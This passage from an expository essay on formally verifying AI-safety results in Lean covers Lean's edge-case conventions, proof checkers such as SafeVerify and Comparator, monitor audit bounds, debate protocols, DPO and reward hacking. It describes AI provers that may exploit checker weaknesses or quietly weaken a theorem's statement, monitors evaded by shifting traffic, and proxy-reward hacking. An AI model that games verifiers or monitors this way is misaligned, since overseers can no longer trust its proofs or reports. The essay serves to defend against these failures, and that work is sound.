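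With only the first 1,000 tosses, covering the 1,001 points takes 1,001 balls of any radius below 1. The bound is 24√(ln 1,001), or about 63, which is loose but true. It grows with the number of tosses. With infinitely many tosses, the covering number is infinite at every radius below 1, the entropy in Lean becomes 0, and the formula gives 1 ≤ 0.

The hypothesis `TotallyBounded s` excludes this case by requiring every covering number to be finite. The theorem also assumes that the entropy integral is finite, but that assumption doesn't exclude this case, because Lean calculates the integral as 0. The second hypothesis is needed when every covering number is finite but the integral isn't. For example, if ln N(ε) grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, its square root grows like 1/ε, which has an infinite integral near 0. Lean also converts this infinity to the real number 0. Zhang and colleagues included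 both hypotheses, so their theorem is correct, but anyone who uses `metricEntropy` in a new theorem has to remember to include them.

Lean similarly defines x/0 as 0 for every real number x. With no audit cases, the observed error rate would be 0/0 = 0, and Hoeffding's margin would be √(ln 100/0) = 0. A theorem that applied the audit formula to n = 0 would be false for any monitor that makes mistakes, so nobody could prove it, and the author would probably notice the missing condition n > 0.

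The convention does more harm inside a definition. Suppose a team calls a monitor "safe" if its observed error rate is at most 1% in every category of request. A category with no cases has an error rate of 0 and passes. A loss with an infinite mean also meets the requirement that the expected loss be at most 0.01, because Lean sets an undefined integral to 0. Lean also sets the supremum of a set of real numbers with no upper bound to 0, so an unbounded loss can meet the requirement that the "largest possible loss" be at most 1. These definitions must also require, respectively, that every category contain cases, that the loss be integrable, and that the set of losses have an upper bound.

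### Hypotheses that can't all be true

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is useless, but its axiom list doesn't change. The hypothesis 1 = 2 in Pechersky's lemma is obviously false, but a contradiction can be hard to spot in a longer theorem.

Suppose a version of the audit bound assumes that the losses are independent, that the first two cases are copies of one request and so always have the same loss, and that the true error rate is 0.012. Each assumption could hold in some audit, but no audit can satisfy all three. If the first two losses are always equal, the monitor gets both cases wrong with probability 0.012, while independence makes this probability 0.012², or 0.000144. Because the assumptions are contradictory, Lean would accept a proof from them that the true error rate is 0, or that it is 1.

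An author can show that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other by constructing an example that satisfies all of them and having Lean check it. The example should resemble the intended use. A monitor that never makes a mistake satisfies the audit bound's hypotheses, but that doesn't show that a realistic monitor can satisfy them. Similarly, an agent with no preferences satisfied Li's axioms, but that didn't make the axioms suitable for agents that have preferences.

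### Checking the checker

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI system has no bad intentions, because a system rewarded in training whenever Lean accepted a proof may have learned to exploit any weakness in the check.

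Running `#print axioms` reveals missing proofs and added axioms. But code that runs inside Lean can sometimes add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The program lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel. Neither check reveals whether an agent has changed the theorem it was supposed to prove.

SafeVerify compares the result with the original task. As Reservoir's *SafeVerify* explains, it takes two compiled files: a target, in which `sorry` stands in for the missing proofs, and a submission that should fill them in. It replays both through the kernel and then checks that:

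- every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and exactly the same statement;
- completed definitions are unchanged;
- the submission uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

If an agent couldn't prove the audit bound and changed the margin from 0.0152 to 0.152, the new theorem would compile with a clean axiom list, but SafeVerify would reject it. But if a finished function in the target calls an unfinished one, SafeVerify lets the submission change both. It also doesn't replay imported files by default, and it can't stop harmful code from running while Lean compiles the submission, so Reservoir suggests compiling in an isolated sandbox.

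A trusted person first writes a challenge file with the statements. Comparator itself builds the submission in a sandbox and checks that the submission's statements, and every definition they depend on, match the challenge file. It then exports the proofs and checks them outside the sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it uses several independently written kernels, so a bad proof would have to get past all of them.

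More than one kernel is useful because kernels can have bugs too. In 2026, AI-assisted testing found several bugs in Lean's kernel, which its developers have since fixed, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). When the proof engineers behind the Gemini example wrote their post, Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports on its public issue tracker under a label for proofs of false statements.

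Even Comparator's strictest setting relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on Comparator and its sandbox working properly, and on the kernels not all sharing a bug. It also relies on the challenge file stating the intended theorem, because a proof of the wrong statement can pass if the challenge file contains the same error.

The *FormalSLT* library uses automatic checks to decide which AI-written changes to accept. *From Agents to Axioms* explains that every machine-written edit is treated as an untrusted proposal and enters the library only if the project compiles, the edit passes a set of checks on the proofs, and an axiom audit finds nothing unexpected. In a run of about 62 hours in May 2026, the project opened 67 proposed changes, accepted 60, and closed or replaced the other seven.

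These rules would not stop an agent from adding a theorem too weak to be useful. To address this, GasStationManager's VibeRegistry, a registry of AI-written formalizations, lets human experts sign off on the statements, in addition to running SafeVerify and Comparator on each project. For a theorem whose proof several kernels have accepted, a faulty statement is probably a much greater risk than a faulty kernel.

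### A true bound that excludes nothing

A correct theorem with a correct statement can still be useless for a particular model. Bagnall and Stewart's bound, for example, covers every possible setting of a model's weights. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits. With a million independent training examples and 99% confidence, the margin between its training error and its true error is

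$$\sqrt{\frac{1.12\times10^{11}\cdot\ln 2+\ln 100}{2\cdot 10^{6}}}\;\approx\;197.$$

Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. The developers would need about 39 billion independent examples to bring the margin below 1, and about 3.9 trillion to bring it to 0.1. The model may still generalize well, since the bound has to cover every setting of the weights, including those that memorize the training examples and fail on everything else.

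Testing the finished model on new examples removes the term B ln 2 and so avoids the problem, as it did for Bagnall and Stewart's networks.

| What the bound covers, with a million examples and 99% confidence | Bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights of Bagnall and Stewart's smallest network | 15,944 | 0.074 |
| Any weights of a model with a million 16-bit parameters | 16 million | 2.4 |
| Any weights of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters | 112 billion | 197 |
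| One finished model of any size, on new examples | None | 0.0015 |

The bound can also be useful when training changes only a small part of the model. Suppose developers start with a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained without these million examples, and use the examples only to set 1,000 new 16-bit numbers. The bound then covers only 16,000 bits of choices, and the margin is again about 0.074. But the developers must be sure that none of the examples were in the original training data, which can be hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

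### When the traffic changes

A test on new examples bounds the error rate only for the distribution the examples came from. Suppose the audited monitor misclassifies 30% of requests in slang and 0.6% of all others. If 2% of the audited traffic is in slang, the monitor's overall error rate is about 1.2%, as observed in the audit. If slang later makes up 20% of the traffic, the error rate rises to about 6.5%, above the audit's upper bound of 2.72%. The theorem is still true, because its p refers to the old traffic.

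One can add to the theorem an assumption that limits how much the traffic changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most τ, the error rate can rise by at most τ. Here τ is 0.18, so the bound becomes 0.0272 + 0.18, or about 0.21. This bound is correct but rather loose, and the team would have to know τ in advance. They can't determine from past cases how future traffic will differ, especially if attackers learn which requests the monitor misses and send more of them.

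### When trained debaters don't follow the theory

Debate theorems assume that the debaters behave in certain ways, and training may not produce debaters that do. Researchers have tested prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, an estimator assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong. They repeat this until the remaining claim is easy to check. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much, and that the estimator plays a best response to the prover's strategy.

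In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles from a language model with about a billion parameters. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages that were often several thousand words long, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities. The penalty was the squared difference from the truth, so a probability of 0.8 for a true claim was penalized by 0.04. The prover's rewards encouraged it to find claims the estimator had misjudged and to break problems down in ways that led to correct answers.

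The debates did not become reliably truthful. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou's explanation is that gradient-based training can fail to find a strategy that is optimal in the theory. Some scores were also misleading. In runs without training, some debates seemed to have a perfect score of 0, but the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, so there was nothing to score.

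Guan and Hou argue that model size does not fully explain the failure. That is hard to establish with debaters this small, and larger models might come closer to a best response. A Lean proof of the protocol's guarantee would not have predicted the result either way, because it would assume a best response. Developers would need separate evidence that their training method produces an estimator that satisfies this assumption.

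### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps limit the use of proofs in AI safety. One of the most ambitious proposals is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

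The relevant "world" for a program that controls access to files is an easily described list of users, files and permissions, but for an AI system that answers chemistry questions, it includes what people do with the answers. Critics expect any mathematical model of the physical world to be a rough approximation that holds for only a short time. A proof based on such a model can still be useful. Engineers also design bridges with approximate models, but they add safety margins and keep inspecting the bridges. Someone would have to establish similar margins for the world model by other means, because a proof that relies on the model can't establish them.

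Compact proofs don't need a world model because they show only that a particular trained network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These transformers had learned to find the largest of several numbers. The obvious proof runs the network on every input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A compact proof instead uses an understanding of the network's internal mechanism to cover many inputs at once. The approach is promising because the proof is about the actual network, and because a better understanding of the mechanism should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

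The 2025 post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* nevertheless calls the work "approximately a negative result". Even for a toy problem, the computation needed for checking grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width. At a cubic rate, going from a width of 32 to 4,096 multiplies the computation by about two million. That increase might be feasible for one important proof, but a large language model also has many layers and a far more complicated mechanism. And nobody can define a correct answer to every prompt as precisely as they can define the largest of four numbers.

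The strongest general criticism comes from Quinn Dougherty, in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. Dougherty had spent four years working with proof assistants and lists four mistakes:

1. The gap between the world and the specification does more damage than the gap between the specification and the program, and a proof closes only the latter.
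2. A proof that nobody understands is only evidence and does not oblige anyone to believe its conclusion.
3. Companies succeed by making products that people want, and proofs slow them down.
4. Specification languages can't express what people care about, such as an AI system not being deceptive.

The evidence supports the first point well. Non-independent sampling, changing traffic and an estimator that doesn't play its best response are all ways the world differs from the specification. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes another gap, between the properties people want and the specification they write. Li's safety condition is an example of this gap, because every AI system satisfies it.

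The second point is weaker than it was. Dougherty imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When a reader of the post objected that a hardware failure during the check would be extremely unlikely, Dougherty replied that a bug in the proof assistant or a mistake in the formalization was more likely. Both are real possibilities, but anyone can now write a short challenge file and check the proof with several independent kernels, without understanding it. If the kernels accept the proof and experts agree on the statement, I think there is little reason left to doubt the conclusion.

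The third point is also weaker now, at least for mathematical theorems, because AI agents can prove a research lemma for a few dollars. It still applies to proofs about trained networks themselves, which remain far too expensive.

The fourth point is the main source of disagreement. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal methods let people oversee very complex AI reasoning, because they need to check only the short statement and its definitions while Lean checks the long proof. Miranda accepts that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, but thinks mathematics can express most of what people care about, including the structure of love. Dougherty, who once spent almost a week trying to work out how to verify that a network had learned particular concepts, doubts that specifications can keep up even with research on how networks work. So far the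 record supports Dougherty's doubt, because the properties people have successfully specified, such as error rates and access rules, are much simpler than honesty.

The two sides agree more about ordinary software. In the discussion of Dougherty's post, an engineer who works on self-driving cars suggested proving modest properties of the code around a neural network, such as that it never leaks memory and always finishes on time, and Dougherty agreed. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* also supports using proofs to secure the infrastructure that AI systems might attack, and to let an AI system run only code that it has proved meets a human-written specification. An attacker could still use a side channel, a route that the specification doesn't mention, so that post treats proofs as one of several layers of defense.

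## Which alignment guarantees could be checked next?

A theorem is worth formalizing in Lean if its statement is precise, existing libraries contain most of what the proof uses, and someone would learn something from the result. An AI agent could probably formalize some alignment theorems in a day, while others still lack a statement that Lean could check.

### The optimum of the KL-regularized objective

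The KL-regularized objective combines a learned reward r with the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. For one prompt with finitely many possible responses y, it is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref). The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^{r(y)/β} and rescales:

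$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, substitute this formula into the KL divergence between π and π\*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)+\ln Z.$$

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the unique optimum and the optimal value is β ln Z. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) proves a PAC-Bayes lemma in the same way.

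Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 0.5. Then Z = (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19, and the optimal policy gives the better response with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.881, for an objective of 0.5 ln 4.19 ≈ 0.717. A policy that always gives the better response earns more reward, but its penalty of 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.347 lowers its objective to 0.653.

In simplified Lean, the upper bound looks like this:

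```lean
theorem kl_optimum [Fintype Y] (p ref r : Y → ℝ) (β : ℝ)
    (h_β : 0 < β)
    (h_ref : ∀ y, 0 < ref y) (h_ref_sum : ∑ y, ref y = 1)
    (h_p : ∀ y, 0 ≤ p y) (h_p_sum : ∑ y, p y = 1) :
    ∑ y, p y * r y - β * ∑ y, p y * log (p y / ref y)
      ≤ β * log (∑ y, ref y * exp (r y / β))
```

The hypothesis `h_ref` is the support condition, and the theorem is false without it. On paper, the penalty is infinite for any policy that uses a response the reference model never gives, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out. In Lean, x/0 and log 0 are both 0, so the penalty for such a response is 0. If the example had a third response with reward 1 and reference probability 0, a policy that always gave it would have an objective of 1 in Lean, above the supposed maximum of 0.717. The theorem must therefore assume that π_ref is positive everywhere, or at least that π(y) = 0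 wherever π_ref(y) = 0. Mathlib's own KL divergence is infinite in this case, but it becomes 0 if it is converted to a real number.

For infinitely many responses, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the general version, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which requires Z to be finite. The optimum is attained if the reward also has a finite average under π\*, but this second condition can fail. For example, let β = 1, and let response k = 2, 3, 4, … have reward ln k and a reference probability proportional to 1/(k² ln² k). Z is finite, but π\* has an infinite expected reward and an infinite penalty, so the objective at π\* is undefined.

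A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the simple version covers it. *FormalSLT* already includes the change-of-measure tools behind PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the same identity.

### From the optimum to direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. All responses to one prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

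$$r(a)-r(b)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

In the example with two responses, the right-hand side is 0.5 ln(0.881/0.5) − 0.5 ln(0.119/0.5) ≈ 1, as it should be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer a to b depends only on this difference. Any policy π therefore implies a probability for every comparison, and DPO looks for the policy that makes the recorded comparisons most likely. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the loss for a comparison that a won as

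$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With unlimited data, π\* is the only policy that minimizes this loss, which would be a good theorem to formalize. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r and every pair of responses has a positive chance of appearing. For each pair, the expected loss is smallest when the implied probability equals the true one, again because a KL divergence is never negative. Since σ is strictly increasing, β ln(π/π_ref) must equal r plus a constant. The probabilities add to 1, which fixes the constant and gives π = π\*.

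Here too the formal version needs a support condition, this time on π. If the reward difference is 0.347 instead of 1 and everything else is unchanged, the true optimum gives the responses probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. But in Lean, a policy that always gives the better response also fits the comparisons perfectly, because Lean sets the logarithm of the other response's zero probability to 0 instead of minus infinity.

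The theorem lets π be any distribution, but real models can represent only some distributions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method that fits a reward model first. With unlimited data and exact optimization, both reach the optimum if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent π\*. If only the policy class is too small to include π\*, the two-stage method still finds the best available policy, while DPO may not. DPO has the advantage when only the reward class is too small to include the true reward.

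Hardly anyone doubts the basic derivation, so a checked proof would be useful mainly as a base for proving theorems like these. No Lean version of the DPO step appears to be public.

### Learning rewards from a finite number of comparisons

With limited data the question is how far the fitted preferences can be from the true ones. Suppose the model gives each answer the score ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a list of features and w has norm at most B. Suppose also that the features of two compared answers differ by a vector of norm at most 1, and that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some w of this kind. Let p be the true probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and p̂ the probability under the w that best fits n independent comparisons. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

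$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{B}{\sqrt n}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof combines standard results. Symmetrization and a contraction inequality bound the excess logarithmic loss by twice the right-hand side. That excess loss is the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preferences, which by Pinsker's inequality is at least the average of 2(p̂ − p)². *FormalSLT* has the contraction inequality and bounds for linear predictors, and *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimates for world models, includes a Lean proof of Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no outcomes. Most of the remaining work is connecting results from different libraries.

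The bound is rather weak. With B = 2 and 10,000 comparisons, it is 0.053 at 99% confidence, which allows a typical error of 23 percentage points. A million comparisons reduce this to about 7 points. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a faster rate in 2023, with a squared error proportional to d/n for d features and n comparisons, but that proof needs a concentration inequality for quadratic forms.

Small errors in probability can also correspond to large errors in reward. If score differences can be as large as B, the error in a score difference can be 2 + e^B + e^{−B} times the error in p̂. This factor is about 9.5 for B = 2 and about 22,000 for B = 10. Once people almost always prefer one answer, further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is.

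The theorem covers only comparisons like those in the data, but a trained policy may write quite different answers. Raheja and Pochhi measure this difference with a coverage constant C, the average ratio of the policy's probability to the data's probability over the policy's own output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to pairs of answers, bounds the policy's average error by √(C · 0.053) in the example. For C = 20 the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous.

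In a related result, Shi and colleagues constructed a task with d features, only k of which matter, where DPO's error is at least of order d/n and reward learning's is at most of order √((k ln d)/n). For d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000, these bounds are about 1 and 0.26, ignoring constants. At n = 100,000 they are 0.01 and 0.026, so the formulas no longer show an advantage for reward learning. A formal statement in Lean would therefore have to specify the range of n.

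### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

A policy hacks a proxy reward if it scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if one reward ranks some policy π strictly above another policy π′ and the other reward ranks π′ strictly above π. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set the same way, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value.

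Their theorem for finite sets of policies applies when at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, which record how often, on average and with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. Every reward R₁ then has a non-trivial partner R₂ such that the two are unhackable but not equivalent.

This is false as printed. Suppose there are only two policies and R₁ ranks the first higher. A non-trivial R₂ either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to R₁, or reverses the order, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the missing hypothesis that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The paper calls the oversight minor, which seems fair, but anyone trying to prove the original statement in Lean would have discovered it.

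The published proof follows a path from R₁ to −R₁ that avoids trivial rewards. A straight line is enough and would be easier to formalize. If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial R₂ works. Otherwise, because the visit counts aren't collinear, there is a reward D whose values on these policies aren't a multiple of R₁'s plus a constant. For each pair that R₁ ranks strictly, let g > 0 be the difference in value under R₁ and d the difference under D. Adding R₁ to D or reversing D's sign, if necessary, makes d positive for at least one such pair. Let t be the smallest value of g/d among the pairs with d > 0, and set R₂ = R₁ − tD. No strict ranking reverses and at least one becomes a tie. They can't all become ties, because then R₁'s values on these policies would equal tD's plus a constant.

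For example, suppose each policy always chooses the same option, either A, B or C, and the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. If D is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, then t = 1 and the proxy's rewards are 2, 2 and 1. The proxy gives A and B the same reward but never reverses a ranking.

Allowing random choices removes this protection. Always choosing B has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 2, while choosing A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise has a true value of 2.2 but a proxy value of only 1.6. The other main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this by showing that if the set of policies contains an open set, every unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards is equivalent. Its proof requires a continuous correspondence between policies and visit counts, which in Lean means working with topology inside an affine subspace. The correspondence also needs a discount factor strictly between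 0 and 1. If the discount factor is 0, for instance, visits after the first step have zero weight, so different policies can have the same counts.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also offers a theorem that bears on safety proofs based on world models. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true and modeled next-state distributions differ by at most δ in total variation distance. Then the two can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, provided that the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

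$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is 101 steps. The proof is short once the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can differ between the two models, is in Lean. None of these results seems to have a public formalization.

### Conformal risk control for monitors

The audit bound measures a monitor whose settings are fixed. Conformal risk control chooses a setting. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the monitor's level of caution. It flags every output with a suspicion score of at least 1 − λ, so at λ = 1 it flags everything. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if output i is harmful and the monitor doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. From n labeled cases the method picks the smallest λ with

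$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, this is the least cautious setting at which the monitor misses at most 99 harmful outputs. The theorem is that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. It assumes that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, and that losses lie between 0 and 1 and never increase as λ increases.

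The proof compares the chosen setting, λ̂, with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the next one, is at most α. The next loss is at most 1, so λ̂ also meets this requirement. Therefore λ′ ≤ λ̂, and the next loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ′. Since λ′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 cases, the next case has the same expected loss at λ′ as each of the others. The average of these losses is at most α, so the expected next loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

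*CARE* (2026), a system that limits errors in AI-written medical summaries, states the theorem with an infimum instead of a minimum, and without two conditions that a Lean version would need:

- The loss has to be right-continuous. Suppose the monitor flags only scores strictly above 1 − λ, and every case is harmful with a score of 0.5. It misses nothing at any λ above 0.5, so the infimum is 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 it misses everything. *CARE*'s search over a finite grid avoids this problem.
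- Some λ must qualify. With α = 0.01 and fewer than 99 cases, none does, because the added 1 already exceeds the limit. Lean sets the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0, which here is the least cautious setting.

Statements of the guarantee also differ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes it as a high-probability bound on the risk among outputs that a system lets through, which is a different theorem from the basic one. The risk among those outputs can be higher than the risk across all outputs. For example, if 1% of all outputs are harmful and get through, but the system passes only 10% of outputs, then 10% of what users receive is harmful. The paper's algorithm does use high-probability bounds, but the basic theorem doesn't provide them.

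The assumption that losses never rise with λ also matters. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a formula for what can go wrong without it. Suppose there are 100 settings, each of which independently misses 5% of cases, and the monitor flags everything if no setting passes the test. With 100 labeled cases and α = 0.02, some setting passes by luck about 98% of the time, so the expected loss is about 4.9%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the assumption with a stability condition, which requires that adding one more case not change the chosen setting's loss much. Many losses relevant to AI agents have no adjustable setting, so *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead adjusts how the agent chooses its actions.

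Two papers from October 2026 partly check their results in Lean. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* checks the deterministic parts but assumes exchangeability after selection. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* checks several finite lemmas but takes the main conformal inequality from earlier work. Neither paper formalizes the exchangeability argument.

That argument should be easy compared with what Lean users have already done. Freer (2026) announced, in the Lean forum post *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, about 43,500 lines of Lean on infinite exchangeable sequences. They were written in just under three months with heavy use of AI. Conformal risk control needs only finitely many cases and one symmetry argument. A checked proof would also be unusually useful, because teams could apply the theorem directly to real monitors and would see every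 condition they have to meet.

### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

The main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong in an earlier preprint because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the July 2026 version. Three new co-authors found and repaired the error. Under the new definition, a way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. The acknowledgments credit Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but no Lean code seems to be public.

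For a debate of depth d, the corrected theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and split the problem stably has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^{d+1}.
- For every prover strategy, some estimator keeps the average payoff to at most the prover's accuracy times 1/ρ^{d+1}, plus η.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest payoff is 1/256, or about 0.004, so η has to be well below that. The estimator's size grows in proportion to 2^{3q}/η², among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims. The term 2^{3q} is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

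The main lemma uses online gradient descent to construct probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Irving's Lean proof of outcome indistinguishability is similar, but in the debate the tests can also depend on the estimator's probabilities. A formalization would need to handle these tests, include the regret bound for online gradient descent, and define circuits whose gates can query the prover.

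*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with a much simpler proof. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. A sensitive block is a set of her answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were all flipped. Bob looks for non-negative weights on the subclaims that add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block and have the smallest total. If that total is above ρ, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on it. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

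If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, and the weight of all the answers is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Repeating this argument for d rounds shows that Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

For example, suppose each claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong to reverse the majority, so Bob can give each one a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates catch it with probability at least 99%. Checking every branch would take 970,299 judgments.

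This proof uses only the weights and an induction over rounds, so it needs no theory of linear programming. A matching lower bound needs linear programming duality, which Dvorak and Kolmogorov proved in Lean in 2024. Under this bound, no method that treats human judgment as a black box can be right 99% of the time with fewer than 0.98ρ^d questions, if every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all distinct. The same definition of sensitivity would help with the single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*, because their robustness condition limits sensitivity to about 1/ε.

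The theorem treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of getting each final question wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. A Lean version that allowed for such errors would be more useful than a direct translation, but somebody has to work out the right theorem first.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

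In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, much as future AI systems may learn from people who know less than they do. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that the strong model can outperform its supervisor. Let g be the true function, f_w the weak model, and f_s the function closest to f_w within a convex set that contains g. With ‖·‖² for the mean squared difference,

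$$\|f_s-g\|^2\;\le\;\|f_w-g\|^2-\|f_s-f_w\|^2.$$

The strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least their disagreement, which developers can measure without true labels. Suppose there are two equally common questions whose true answers are both 1, and the strong model can learn only constant functions. If the weak labels are 1.5 and 0.7, the strong model learns 1.1. The weak model's error is 0.17, the disagreement is 0.16, and the strong model's error is 0.01.

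The proof is Pythagoras's theorem for projections onto convex sets. Mathlib already has the key fact, that the angle at f_s between f_w and g is at least 90 degrees, so a formal proof should be short.

The guarantee can fail without convexity. For example, if the strong model can learn only the constants 0 and 1, the truth is 0 and the weak label is 0.6, it will learn 1, and the squared error rises from 0.36 to 1. The convexity assumption is suitable when only the strong model's final linear layer is trained, but not when all its weights are. The strong model also gains nothing if it can copy the weak model's mistakes exactly, because the disagreement between them is then zero.

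*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, which include KL divergence, so it covers classifiers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption but adds an extra term, which can be positive. These versions would need more library work. No formalization of any of them appears to be public.

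### Infra-Bayesian theory

Ordinary learning theory often assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian theory for alignment. It replaces each probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, and the agent maximizes its worst-case expected reward over that set. This lets a hypothesis describe part of the world without specifying the rest.

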